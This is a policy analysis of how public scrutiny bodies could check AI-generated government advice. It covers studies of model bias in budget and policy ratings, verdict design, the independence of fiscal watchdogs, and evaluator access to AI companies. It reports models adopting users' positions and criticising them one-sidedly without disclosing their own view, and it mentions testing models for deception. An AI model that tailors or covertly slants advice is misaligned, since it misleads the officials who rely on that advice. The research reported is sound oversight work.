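In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) had GPT-4o mini play a minister or central banker and rate proposed policies from 0 to 100. The 640 scenarios covered five kinds of policy and varied seven predicted effects, and the model rated each scenario 100 times. High unemployment lowered the average rating by 16 points, high inequality and environmental harm by 14 each, and financial instability by 13. High public debt lowered it by 9 and high inflation by 7, while strong growth raised it by only 3. Unemployment also had the largest effect when four other models rated the fiscal stimulus scenarios.

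Chupilkin describes these priorities as left of centre, but their ranking depends on how large he chose to make each effect. Strong growth meant 2 percentage points above the forecast, and even weak growth meant 0.5 points above it. All five models are also old. The method is still useful because a scrutiny body could run the same test on the ministry's current system in a day.

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 divide a national social budget among twelve areas. Each model did this six times for Spain, with a budget of $390 billion, and six times for Germany, with $1.2 trillion. On average, the models gave pensions 15% of the budget in Spain and 14% in Germany, and housing between 8% and 9%. In actual European social spending, pensions get 40% to 45% and housing about 2%. The models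 also differed from each other, with Claude giving pensions 26% in Spain and GPT-4o giving them 8%. Only Claude changed its priorities much between the two countries.

Part of the pension gap comes from the study's design. The models had to fund education, justice and the environment from the same budget, but the benchmark for actual spending leaves these out. If we count only pensions, health, family, housing and employment, pensions get about a quarter of the models' spending and about half of the benchmark's. The gap is still large, but smaller than in the raw shares. The statistical tests are less reliable. With 24 runs per country, the test statistic for differences between models can't exceed 23, but the paper reports values up to 49.5, probably because it counted subcategories as separate runs.

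A more basic problem with calling the gap a bias is that current spending reflects past promises to pensioners, and a government may have good reasons to change it. The prompts also mentioned Spain's housing crisis and Germany's housing shortages, so the models may just have responded to those details. The experiment is good evidence that the models' priorities differ from those in existing budgets, but it can't show which are better.

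Values can also affect the accuracy of answers to factual questions, and a scrutiny body can measure this effect. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, asked 20 models to predict the direction of economic effects that published studies had measured. They focused on effects where supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results, such as the effect of a minimum wage on hiring. Seventeen models were more accurate when the evidence matched what supporters of intervention would expect. The average gap in accuracy was 8.5 percentage points for closed models and 14.2 for open ones. It was about 15 points for questions on welfare and redistribution, but only 1 point for trade. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 had a slight gap in the opposite direction.

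The evidence favoured intervention in 58% of these cases, so a model that guessed the more common answer when unsure would show some of the same gap even if it had no ideological bias. The cause matters little to a body that wants accurate advice. If the ministry's system tends to overestimate the benefits of redistribution, the body should examine the system's forecasts for the cash transfer more closely.

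A system's advice may depend on the minister's views as well as its own. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested six recent models on 220 contested questions, including 50 about public policy. They first made each model choose a side, then asked it for help in a new conversation in which the user already leaned one way. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral 14B and Qwen3.8-27B mostly adopted the user's position. Grok 4.6 tended to push its own. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B gave no verdict in about 88% of their replies.

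A model can favour one side even when its reply gives no verdict. When forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions, and Sonnet on 4%. Across all topics, the models criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies when they had chosen the other side, but in only 16% when they agreed with the user. In 85% of the critical replies, the model didn't disclose its own view.

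All six models could argue either side at nearly full strength when asked to. The ministry should therefore ask its system for the best case for the transfer and the best case for the subsidy, instead of asking which is fairer. It could also ask again on behalf of a minister with the opposite view, as the scoring body might for the claim rate, to see whether the prompt had influenced the recommendation.

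### Is the housing change fairer?

The ministry's claim of fairness combines facts, forecasts and a moral standard, and it depends on which alternatives the ministry compared with the transfer.

| Part of the claim | Housing example | Who can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | What families in each area earn and receive now | The body, from benefit and income records |
| Forecasts | Who will claim the transfer, and how much rents will rise | Nobody yet, but the body can estimate now and check later |
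| Standard of fairness | Equal payments, more for the poorest, or no losses for current recipients | Elected officials |
| Options never considered | Repairing the subsidy, building homes or changing planning rules | Nobody completely, but outsiders can suggest more |

The subsidy costs $20 billion a year and the transfer would cost $19.8 billion, so the government would save $0.2 billion a year and families would receive that much less. Suppose families in cheap towns would gain $1.8 billion a year and families in expensive cities would lose $2 billion. The reform is fair if fairness means equal payments, because every eligible family gets $9,900, but it is unfair if fairness means that no current recipient should lose.

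A standard that favours poorer families has to define "poor". Suppose the town families' median income is 50% of the national median and the city families' is 60%. With the UK weights, the gain counts as $4.4 billion and the loss as $3.9 billion, a net gain for families of about $0.5 billion a year. But city families pay higher rents. If income after housing costs is 55% of the national median for the town families and 45% for the city families, the same weights produce a net loss of $1.7 billion. An AI system could correctly report either result, and a minister who saw only one wouldn't know that it depended on how the system measured income.

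The ministry also limited the options by asking how to get more out of the housing budget, which gave the system little reason to suggest changing planning rules or moving money from another budget. The UK government recommends that officials start with a long list of options and always compare them with leaving things as they are. But its summary measures of value only compare ways of meeting the same objective, so whoever writes the objective rules out many alternatives before the analysis starts. The social budget experiment had this limit too, because the models had to spend the whole budget on twelve areas and couldn't propose a tax cut instead.

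Luo and colleagues warn that such choices are largely invisible by the time a simulation's results reach lawmakers. The body could make them easier to see by publishing the ministry's objective and the options it rejected. It could also give the original problem to a different AI system without mentioning cash transfers, and invite tenants, landlords and opposition parties to suggest alternatives. Because even a long list of alternatives would be incomplete, the body could certify that the transfer performed better than five named alternatives on a stated measure, but not that it was the best policy available.

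### Publishing results under several standards

The body could publish the housing results under each standard and leave the choice to elected officials. Some of the experts who reviewed the 2023 US guidance argued similarly about discount rates. Blomquist (2024) quotes Cary Coglianese's warning that a single rate would convey "a false sense of precision" and Joseph Aldy's concern that one rate would not reflect the uncertainty.

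Freeman and Groom take the opposite view. They want the UK to use one discount rate for any given level of risk and length of time, and to stop testing alternative rates. They think a present value should express the Treasury's single best view of social welfare. For projects that affect future generations, they want officials to publish the undiscounted costs and benefits over time, so that people can discuss fairness separately.

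A single rate makes it harder for ministries to choose the rate that favours their own projects. This is a strong reason to use one when ministries compete for the same money, but a weaker reason when elected officials are deciding what they owe to different groups. The body could therefore calculate costs and savings with one standard method, and publish the effects on fairness under several standards alongside them.

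Choosing those standards is a use of power. If every standard on the list concerns income, a legislator who thinks long-standing tenants deserve priority won't find that view among the results. An extreme standard could also make the one next to it look moderate. Luo and colleagues worry that simulations turn political questions into technical ones, and move authority from accountable policymakers to modelling teams and the people who commission them. They want affected communities to help choose the scenarios and the measures of success before anyone builds the model.

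This is a good objection to letting the body choose the standards alone, but not to publishing results under several standards. A body that publishes one result has also chosen a standard, and legislators are less likely to notice the choice. The legislature could approve a short list of standards before it knows which proposals they will favour, and let the opposition add one for a particular proposal. A new majority could still change the list, as successive US administrations changed the discount rate. The body should then publish results under the old and new lists for a few years, to show how much of any difference in results comes from the change in standards.

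A long list would give politicians more results to pick from, so the body should also calculate which value choices affect the answer. In the housing example, if it measures income before housing costs, families gain overall at any exponent above about 0.58, which includes the whole plausible range of 1 to 1.5. If it measures income after housing costs, they lose overall at every exponent in that range. Legislators who accept this kind of weighting therefore need to decide whether rent should count when the government judges how poor a family is, but they don't need to settle how strongly to favour the poor.

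## Deciding what a verdict says and what follows from it

After a scrutiny body checks a recommendation, it has to decide how to report its findings, and legislators have to decide what happens next. These choices depend on each other. A body that is often wrong does little damage if it can only publish its opinion, but a lot if it can block a policy.

### The forms a verdict can take

| Form | Example for the housing proposal | Main weakness |
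|---|---|---|
| Number | The transfer would cost $0.5 billion more than the subsidy | It covers only what the body can estimate |
| Certificate | The $2 billion saving is a reasonable estimate | Readers may think it covers the whole proposal |
| Graded opinion | Positive, with reservations about rents | One grade can hide a serious flaw |
| List of objections | The ministry has no evidence for the 80% claim rate | It can mix serious flaws with trivial ones |
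| Statement that the body cannot assess the advice | The ministry hasn't defined what counts as housing a family | Ministries may prefer it to a rejection |

CBO publishes numbers, the OBR issues certificates and the EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board gives grades. Italy's Court of Auditors, which oversees public spending, produced a list of objections to plans for a bridge from the mainland to Sicily. 9colonne's *Bridge over the Strait* reports that the court found the government's approval short on reasoning and closer to a "survey" than an assessment. The court questioned the traffic forecasts, which were crucial to the economic case for the bridge, and a difference of about €20 million between two cost figures of roughly €10.5 billion. That difference is only 0.2% of the cost, while worse traffic forecasts could mean the bridge isn't worth building. A list of objections is more useful if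 the body ranks them by how much each could change the conclusion.

A body also needs to be able to report that it can't assess the advice, or it will have to guess. The consequences of that verdict should depend on the reason for it. If the ministry withheld its records, the consequences should be the same as for a rejection, since ministries would otherwise learn to withhold them. If no country has tried anything like the policy, the ministry isn't at fault, and legislators might reasonably approve a trial.

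Because the claims in the housing proposal could earn different verdicts, the body should publish one for each instead of a single grade.

### What a certificate is worth

Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 10% are seriously flawed. Reviewers catch 70% of the flawed ones and wrongly reject 10% of the sound ones. They certify 30 flawed recommendations and 810 sound ones, so 3.6% of the certified advice is flawed. If they caught only 20% of the flawed ones, 9% of the certified advice would be flawed, compared with 10% before review, so legislators would learn almost nothing from the certificate.

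In general, if *b* is the share of advice that is flawed, *d* the share of flawed advice that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of sound advice that they wrongly reject, the flawed share of certified advice is:

*b*(1 − *d*) / (*b*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*))

| Flawed advice caught | Number certified | Flawed share of certified advice | Number rejected | Flawed share of rejected advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
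| 90% | 820 | 1.2% | 180 | 50% |
| 70% | 840 | 3.6% | 160 | 44% |
| 20% | 890 | 9.0% | 110 | 18% |
| 10% | 900 | 10.0% | 100 | 10% |

In the last row, reviewers reject flawed and sound advice equally often, so their verdicts don't help distinguish the two. The body could estimate its own row by planting errors in the advice it reviews, and should publish the result with its certificates.

Even when reviewers catch 70% of the flawed advice, a rejected recommendation is more likely to be sound than flawed, because they reject 90 sound recommendations and 70 flawed ones. Letting rejections block policies would do more good than harm only if adopting a flawed recommendation were at least 1.3 times as harmful as losing a sound one. If reviewers caught 20%, it would have to be at least 4.5 times as harmful.

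With a more capable adviser, a larger share of the rejected recommendations would be sound. Suppose only 2% of 1,000 recommendations were flawed, and reviewers caught 20% of those but also rejected 10% of the sound ones. They would reject 4 flawed recommendations and 98 sound ones, and 1.8% of the recommendations they certified would still be flawed. The body might still be worth having if the few flaws were disastrous, but it would need a way to discard its false alarms.

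Certificates can also make officials less careful. Suppose a ministry's staff would have caught 40 of the 100 flawed recommendations themselves, but stop checking because a scrutiny body now does it. If the body catches 20, the ministry adopts 80 flawed recommendations instead of 60. Some AI judges behaved this way when Elasky and colleagues gave them a critic. Caputo suggests monitoring how often officials override an AI system and whether they approve its output faster than they could have read it. A scrutiny body could watch for the same signs in ministries that receive its certificates and among its own reviewers.

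### From publicity to a veto

The mildest consequence is publicity. Agencies in Victoria, Australia, have no legal duty to accept the Auditor-General's recommendations, carry them out or report on them publicly, but the Auditor-General's Office publishes their responses, according to its *Responses to Performance Engagement Recommendations* (2025). Publicity can have some effect. In British Columbia, Canada, government organisations had implemented 66% of 151 recommendations from audits published between 2019 and 2023, according to ILR Today's *Government implemented two-thirds of recommendations to improve programs and services* (2025). This figure doesn't show how many they would have implemented without publicity, or whether the remaining third included the most important ones.

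A stronger rule is comply or explain, which requires a government either to follow a finding or to say publicly why it doesn't. A directive from the Council of the European Union (2024) applies this rule to assessments by national fiscal institutions and gives governments two months to publish an explanation. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2023)242* shows that the Commission had proposed one month. The Commission also wanted the rule to cover assessments of how policies affect growth and the public finances. In the final version, the institutions' tasks concern forecasts, fiscal rules and budget frameworks, so the rule would need adapting to cover individual policy recommendations.

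Governments had until the end of 2025 to put the directive into national law. The European Fiscal Board's *Transposition of the revised national budgetary frameworks directive* (2026) found that some had made genuine efforts, while others had done the minimum or nothing yet. It is too early to judge the new rule, but older arrangements give some idea of what to expect. Greece's fiscal council told the European Commission that the government had never reacted to any of its reports (*Commission Staff Working Document*, 2025). Most of that silence was probably legal, because until 2025 the government only had to respond to opinions on one procedure for correcting budget deviations. In Austria, which relies on a voluntary commitment, the official reply in 2024 took more than two months and attracted little press coverage. Spain's duty to respond covers only reports on subjects listed in the fiscal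 institution's founding law.

A government's legal duty to respond may matter less than custom. The European Commission's *The capacity and tasks of independent fiscal institutions in the EU* (2025) notes that the Danish and Dutch governments traditionally respond to their long-established institutions without such a duty, and that a duty doesn't guarantee a meaningful reply. Replies don't guarantee action either. EU IFIs, the network of these institutions, reports that the compliance procedures are active but that the same problems recur without correction.

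AI could further weaken the comply-or-explain rule, which works partly because disagreeing takes effort. The Australian Capital Territory (ACT) Legislative Assembly's *Performance Audit Recommendations Observations (2025)* quotes guidelines that require the government to explain in detail when it disagrees with an audit recommendation, but let it reply "noted" if it considers that no specific action is needed. For AI advice, the rule should require the minister to name the disputed assumption and supply evidence for another one. The scoring body could then publish a short response so that readers can see whether the minister has answered the objection.

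A legislature can also make it harder to pass a proposal that has a bad verdict or none. In the US Senate, a member can object to a bill by raising a point of order, a claim that it breaks a rule. The Senate Budget Committee's *Budget Points of Order* lists more than 20 that concern the budget. Waiving most of them takes 60 of the 100 votes. If an objection to a whole bill succeeds, the bill goes back to committee. The Senate Budget Committee says the bill can't return to the floor until somebody has corrected the violation. Other objections remove only the offending provision.

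The Senate enforces a budget rule only if a senator objects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Points of Order in the Congressional Budget Process*. Senators can also waive several objections with a single vote. When a rule depends on a number, as the deficit limits do, the majority has a reason to fight over how to calculate it, as happened with the Senate's baseline in 2025.

One of these rules avoids that problem. The Senate can't consider a bill from a committee until CBO has published an estimate of its mandates, the duties it would impose on state and local governments or private companies. The rule applies whatever the estimate is, and waiving it takes 50 votes. A legislature could similarly refuse to vote on a major proposal based on AI advice until the scrutiny body had published a verdict. A harsh verdict wouldn't block the vote, so a mistaken one would do limited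 damage.

Some reviewers, such as OIRA and the EU board, can return a document to its author. This works well when AI advice contains an identifiable error, since the ministry can correct it and resubmit, but poorly when the disagreement is about values, because there may be nothing to correct.

Italy's Court of Auditors came close to a veto in October 2025, when it refused to approve the €13.5 billion bridge to Sicily (Euronews, 2025). The prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, called the ruling "an intolerable intrusion" and promised to go ahead. According to Newsday, the refusal could delay the project for a long time and might force the government to hold a new vote to override the court, but it could not block the project permanently.

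Baird Maritime's *A bridge too far?* reports that the court found gaps in the paperwork, procedural shortcuts and possible breaches of EU environmental and procurement rules. The transport minister had disregarded recommendations from his own technicians, and the court's refusal confirmed their fears. The court's objections mostly concerned questions of law, on which it is reasonable for a court to have the final say. A scoring body's veto over policy forecasts would be much harder to justify. Legislators may have good reasons to take a risk that the body would not, and a body that rejects mostly sound advice would block many good policies.

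### Certificates that protect officials

An official who follows certified advice can blame the certifier if the policy fails. Italy has put a version of this into law. Its Court of Auditors checks the legality of certain government acts before they take effect. According to a summary by Italy's fire service (Vigili del Fuoco, 2026), a January 2026 law gives the court 30 days to review an act. If the court misses the deadline, the act takes effect as though approved, and the officials no longer risk having to pay for the losses it causes. For contract awards, the law also requires the court to give reasons for refusing approval (*Legge 07 gennaio 2026 n. 1*, 2026).

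Such protection can be justified, since officials who fear personal ruin may avoid useful decisions. But an official can now get it even if no one has read the act. De Leonardis, who analyses the law, asks the legislature to correct its treatment of tacit approval. He also discusses the repeal of a phrase that had limited the protection to the aspects of an act that the court reviewed. If a similar rule applied to AI advice, the minister could be safe from blame when rents rose, even though the body had checked only the arithmetic of the housing proposal.

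Ministers can also use the AI system to avoid responsibility for their decisions. Caputo calls this value laundering, because it makes a political choice look like a technical result. He would require agencies to explain how they chose the settings that involve values, such as which error rates to tolerate. A scrutiny body could make this worse if its certificate made a disputed standard of fairness look neutral, so the law should keep the minister responsible for the decision.

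### Proposals for reviewing AI in government

Caputo proposes three layers of review for US agencies' AI systems. Units inside each agency would document and test the systems. The Government Accountability Office and the inspectors general, who investigate individual agencies, would check that work from outside. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body experienced in testing models, could help set the standards. A central office would review the systems with the largest effects, as the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) does for regulations.

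If an agency met the audit requirements, courts would presume the technical side of its decision was reasonable. Challengers could overcome the presumption by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the agency's tests missed. Caputo calls this "deference to audit". It would give agencies a reason to test their systems, and would be safer than Italy's rule because silence would provide no protection.

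Each layer leaves a problem unsolved. Caputo acknowledges that internal auditors may lack independence or share their colleagues' blind spots, that the outside auditors would need more technical capacity, and that it is unclear where the central office should sit. If the office joined OIRA, it would answer to the president whose agencies it was checking. The audits would also not check individual recommendations, and courts would not see advice that never led to a rule or a decision on someone's case.

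The plan also depends on audits staying cheap. Caputo says that if their cost rises in line with the complexity of the models, his proposal fails and adds another layer of paperwork. Agencies could test this early by recording what each audit costs as they adopt newer models.

Caputo also suggests that the Congressional Budget Office and other support agencies build AI tools for legislators. Staff could ask such a tool which assumptions most affect a cost estimate, or how the result changes with a different discount rate. This would help legislators find questions to ask, but nobody would have the job of giving a verdict. Caputo also concedes that AI can't make Congress supervise agencies if it doesn't want to.

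*Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) proposes a research institute with about 14 scholars and a budget of $12 million a year. It would study how governments and companies behave as AI advances, analyse incidents, and work out scenarios for regulators. Its research could help a scrutiny body understand AI suppliers' incentives. But the institute would not review advice that governments receive, and Wallsten designed it to work without the access to companies' models or training data that an auditor would often need.

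### Triggers, deadlines, emergencies and appeals

A body that reviews AI advice needs a rule for what it reviews. Australia's experience suggests that relying on ministries to disclose their use of AI would miss many cases. The federal government told most agencies to publish statements about their use of AI by February 2025. *Agencies must embrace AI transparency* (Open Forum, 2025) reports that six months after the deadline, researchers could easily find statements for only 29 of 224 agencies, and a deeper search turned up 101. Some of the rest may have been exempt. Still, a ministry could avoid review by saying that its staff wrote the advice. A rule based on the proposal's effects, such as its cost or the number of people affected, is harder to avoid and would also catch bad advice written by people.

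The body also needs deadlines, or a government could fairly complain that it blocks policies by delaying them. If the body misses a deadline, it should publish a notice that it has not reviewed the advice, and never certify the advice by default. In the earlier example, suppose reviewers who catch 70% of flawed advice have time for only 500 of the 1,000 recommendations, and the other 500 are certified automatically. The flawed share of certified advice then rises from 3.6% to 7.1%. A ministry with an AI system could cause this deliberately by submitting more proposals than the body can read.

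In an emergency, a government may have to act before any review is possible. Someone else should then be able to question whether the emergency is real. US senators can object to an emergency label that exempts spending from legal limits. In Spain, parliament must approve any suspension of the budget-balance rule by an absolute majority, after the fiscal institution has assessed whether the circumstances are exceptional. Spain first suspended the rule in 2020 and, even with these checks, kept it suspended through 2023. The European Commission's 2023 proposal would have required clear time limits on such exceptions, but the final EU directive does not require them. An emergency measure based on AI advice could expire after six months unless the government had submitted the analysis for review.

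Ministries should be able to appeal against rejections, since many of these may be mistaken. The body could pass the case to reviewers who haven't seen the first verdict. It should accept only appeals that contain new evidence or identify a specific error, because an AI system can produce general complaints without limit. Tenants, landlords and opposition parties also need a way to challenge a certificate, since a ministry won't appeal against a verdict in its favour.

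If a challenge succeeds after a policy has started, cancelling the policy may hurt people who have come to depend on it. Caputo raises this problem for AI systems that decide benefit claims, where cancelling every decision could affect millions of people whom the flaw did not affect. He suggests that courts could often leave the decisions in force while the agency reconsiders the matter. A scrutiny body that withdrew its certificate for the housing transfer could likewise ask the ministry to correct the analysis while families kept receiving payments.

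### Certifying advice or only contesting it

A body could avoid some of these problems by never approving anything. It would choose which advice to examine and publish an objection when it found a serious flaw. Officials couldn't use its silence as protection, and a flood of proposals would leave more of them unexamined but wouldn't get any of them approved. The body could also find more flaws by concentrating on risky cases. Suppose 10% of recommendations are flawed and its reviewers catch 70% of the flawed ones they examine. If they examined 100 recommendations at random, they would expect to find 7 flawed ones. If they could pick out 100 of which 30% were flawed, they would expect to find 21.

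Objections are also more reliable than certificates when the AI system is more capable than the reviewers. To certify a forecast, reviewers have to be confident that they have missed nothing important, but to contest it they only need to find and explain one important error. The ministry and outside experts could then check each objection and dismiss many of the false alarms that would otherwise count as rejections.

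A body that chooses its own cases can choose them for political reasons, or appear to. It could reduce this risk by publishing its selection criteria and picking some cases at random, which would also help it estimate how much of the remaining advice is flawed. Legislators may still take its silence about a piece of advice as approval, even if it repeatedly says otherwise. Some budget rules also can't work without an official number.

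The body should probably certify only the claims it can reproduce and contest the rest. In the housing example, it could certify that 2.5 million families are eligible and that the ministry's code produces a $2 billion saving from the ministry's assumptions. It could object to the 80% claim rate and to the assumption that rents won't rise. If it found nothing wrong with another forecast in the proposal, it should say only that it found no errors, and report the share of planted errors its reviewers usually miss.

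## Protecting the body's independence from governments and AI suppliers

A scrutiny body's verdict is of little use if the government can stop the body from publishing it or choose a head who will soften it. A body that checks AI policy advice must also guard its independence from AI companies, because it may need their permission to examine their models.

The OECD's 2014 *Principles for Independent Fiscal Institutions* is the usual standard for protecting budget offices from governments. Most of the protection in its 22 principles comes from six safeguards: appointment on merit, removal only for cause, a secure budget, legal access to information, freedom to publish, and external evaluation. Each of these safeguards can fail, sometimes without anyone breaking a law.

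### Appointing the head

The OECD recommends choosing heads for their competence, regardless of party, and fixing their terms in law, ideally for longer than an electoral cycle. Canada follows most of this advice. Under the *Parliament of Canada Act* (1985), the cabinet appoints a Parliamentary Budget Officer for seven years, after consulting party leaders and getting the approval of both houses. But when the post is vacant, the cabinet can appoint anyone for up to six months without asking Parliament.

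Yves Giroux's term as budget officer ended on 2 September 2025. He learned by phone that day that the government wouldn't renew it, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates' *Evidence* (2026). Jason Jacques replaced him as interim officer with about a day's notice. Although Jacques soon called the government's fiscal path "unsustainable", members of Parliament still asked him whether he had donated to the governing party. He told the committee that the way he got the job had created a perception of partisanship.

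Jacques's term expired at 5 p.m. on 2 March 2026, and the cabinet had not named a successor. Four days earlier, the government had presented its main spending estimates to Parliament, during a programme of $60 billion in cuts. Under Canadian law, only the budget officer can publish reports, accept requests and demand information. A government spokesman told CJME that the office's work continued under its senior staff. The staff of about 40 could continue existing projects, but The Canadian Press' *There's no PBO* (2026) confirms that they couldn't publish anything, so legislators couldn't read the results.

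Canada's budget officer post was vacant for 51 days. Annette Ryan, a senior public servant, filled it on 22 April with the approval of both houses, according to the Prime Minister of Canada (2026). Her office has since challenged the government's promise to spend less and invest more, as The Canadian Press' *Federal government spending up $331.6 billion under Carney, budget watchdog says* (2026) reports. But the Government of Canada's online version of the appointment rule had not changed by 21 June, so the office could be left without an officer again when another term ends.

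None of the OECD's 22 principles mentions vacancies. Portuguese law sets a deadline for choosing the next head before the current term ends, and in Ontario someone from inside the office takes over. Jacques wanted Parliament to give the legal powers to the office instead of the officer. That seems the most reliable fix, because the office would keep its powers however long politicians took to fill the post.

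Richard Hughes resigned as chair of the UK's OBR on 1 December 2025 because it had accidentally released its forecast before the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, began her Budget speech. Under the Treasury's *Update on the Chair of the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR)* (2025), the chancellor chooses the chair but needs the consent of Parliament's Treasury Committee. The committee approved Jonathan Haskel, a former Bank of England policymaker, on 16 July 2026, more than seven months after Hughes resigned (Angeloni, 2026, *Ex-MPC member Jonathan Haskel approved as OBR chair*).

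This vacancy did less damage than Canada's because UK law makes the OBR itself responsible for reporting, and because a committee leads it. The bigger risk was a compliant successor. In *A strong OBR is in everyone's interests*, Tetlow describes a fractious relationship between Reeves and Hughes's OBR, and warns that a chair who seemed sympathetic to the government would damage confidence in the public finances. The Treasury Committee judged Haskel to be professionally independent. Requiring its consent to the appointment is a useful safeguard, though the committee can't propose a better nominee when it rejects a bad one.

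GAO, the US audit office, handles vacancies best. Gene Dodaro's 15-year term as its head ended on 29 December 2025. The law required him to designate an acting head from GAO's staff, and GAO's *Acting U.S. Comptroller General* confirms that Orice Williams Brown has the full powers of the post until the Senate confirms a successor. GAO still lists her as acting head.

Choosing a permanent head is riskier, because the president nominates the person who will audit his administration. A commission of ten congressional leaders recommends at least three candidates, but the president can ask for more names. GAO has found several of the current administration's spending freezes illegal. A former GAO head said in Roll Call's *GAO chief's pending exit tees up battle for a successor* that the executive branch was "at war with GAO". The last two vacancies each took about two years to fill. Another long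 wait may protect GAO, since its own former head chose the person now in charge.

### Removing the head

The OECD says the law should specify the grounds and procedure for dismissing the head of an independent fiscal institution. In Canada, the cabinet can remove the budget officer only for cause and at the request of both houses of Parliament. Congress can remove the head of GAO only by impeachment or by a joint resolution for a cause listed in law.

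CBO's director is much easier to remove. Under the 1974 budget law, either chamber can do it by resolution, without giving a reason. On 15 January 2026 a House member introduced such a resolution against the director, Phillip Swagel. The Congressional Record index on GovInfo, which has entries up to at least early May, lists no vote on it. The index also lists a bill from the same day about renaming the office the "China Budget Office", so the resolution may have been mainly a protest. But a House majority that disliked an estimate could remove the director within days. The current term ends on 3 January 2027, but the law lets a director stay until a successor takes over, which avoids Canada's problem.

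### Money, information and outside reviews

The OECD suggests protecting scoring bodies' budgets by treating them like those of audit offices and committing money for several years. Canada's budget officer proposes a budget each year, and the Speakers of both houses must approve it before it goes to the government. Austria's fiscal council has fewer formal protections. According to the European Commission, the law names the source of its funding but not the amount, and the central bank employs its staff and provides its offices. The council considered its funding comfortable in 2024, but it relies on the central bank's goodwill.

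The House's spending bill for fiscal year 2026 would have cut GAO's budget by almost half, from about $812 million to about $415 million, but the final law kept its funding flat. After a cut that large, an audit office could still produce its next report, but it would have to choose which audits to give up. A body that checks AI advice could lose its most important tests to even a small cut if the government took the money from its computing budget.

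Access to information often fails even where the law guarantees it. The Office of the Parliamentary Budget Officer (2026) sent Canadian departments and state-owned companies 102 requests in 2025–26 and got full answers to 72. Another 15 answers were partial, 7 requests concerned information that didn't exist or that the recipients couldn't disclose, and 8 got no reply. In November 2025 five departments missed a deadline for details of planned cuts. The office formally notified both Speakers, and its staff appeared before a parliamentary committee. This publicity got the departments to provide the information, but too late for a timely analysis.

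The legal exceptions would cause more trouble for a body that checks AI advice. The Canadian budget officer can't demand cabinet confidences, and the office complains that it needs some confidential material, such as the government's own estimates of what bills would cost. Under the same rules, a housing ministry could put its AI system's advice in a cabinet paper and refuse to share it. The Canadian officer's right of access also covers only information "under the control of the department", which might exclude logs that the AI supplier keeps. The law for a new body should specifically give it access to prompts, outputs and the supplier's records.

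The OECD also recommends that institutions publish their reports in their own name, with the data and methods, and set release dates in advance. A fixed date makes any delay obvious. The OBR's accident shows that the body also needs to keep drafts secure until release, especially if they contain an AI company's secrets.

External evaluation can find weak points but can't fix them. On his first day, Jacques commissioned an OECD review of his office, which had gone almost 20 years without one. The OECD published it in late February 2026, and the office came top of the OECD's index of fiscal advocacy. Days later, the office lost the power to publish. The OECD had warned about late appointments and interim heads and recommended cross-party backing for interim arrangements, but only Parliament could change the law. Some institutions avoid even this scrutiny. Austria's fiscal council has never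 had an independent external review, and the research institute that produces the country's official economic forecasts didn't publish the one it had in 2021.

### What AI companies have agreed to

A scrutiny body can test a model's answers as an ordinary customer, but it needs the company's cooperation to find out how the model was trained or to test a withdrawn version. Two companies have recently given private organisations closer access for safety assessments. Checking a model's safety differs from checking policy advice, but the terms of access show what AI companies currently accept.

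In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the evaluation group METR "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff can use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require some redactions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

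METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that evidence had been redacted. It also listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the reasoning.

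On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups. One of them, Transluce, sets out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce will have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and will review how OpenAI tests them for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any requests for more access. It can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. Transluce can disclose which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

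Apollo Research, another of the four, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also describes a right to explain the limits of its work publicly. But if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts the team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

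OpenAI's chief executive had promised employee-like access in September. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall short of the promise, and Transluce doesn't consider its access comparable to an employee's. The two companies differ less on publication than on access, because both can restrict the evidence and both let assessors disclose the restrictions. OpenAI can also request delays. Under its agreement with Transluce, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted report. This part of the agreement is a useful model for a public body, which could send its unredacted reports to a committee of the legislature instead.

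Gyges (2026), a harsher critic, doubts in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that such arrangements provide any real check. He points out that some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, that METR shares a research centre with some of them, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority. He wrote this a month before METR's access began. METR had disclosed the social ties itself, and its openness about the redactions suggests that it isn't simply compliant. But revocable access would be a serious weakness for a public body, which might hesitate to publish a damaging finding if it could lose access to the next model.

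### Terms a public body could accept

| Term | Who agreed to it | Could a public body accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| The company can't veto conclusions | Anthropic and METR | Yes, and it should insist on this |
| The company can have confidential details redacted | Anthropic and METR; OpenAI and Transluce | Yes, if a legislative committee can read the full report |
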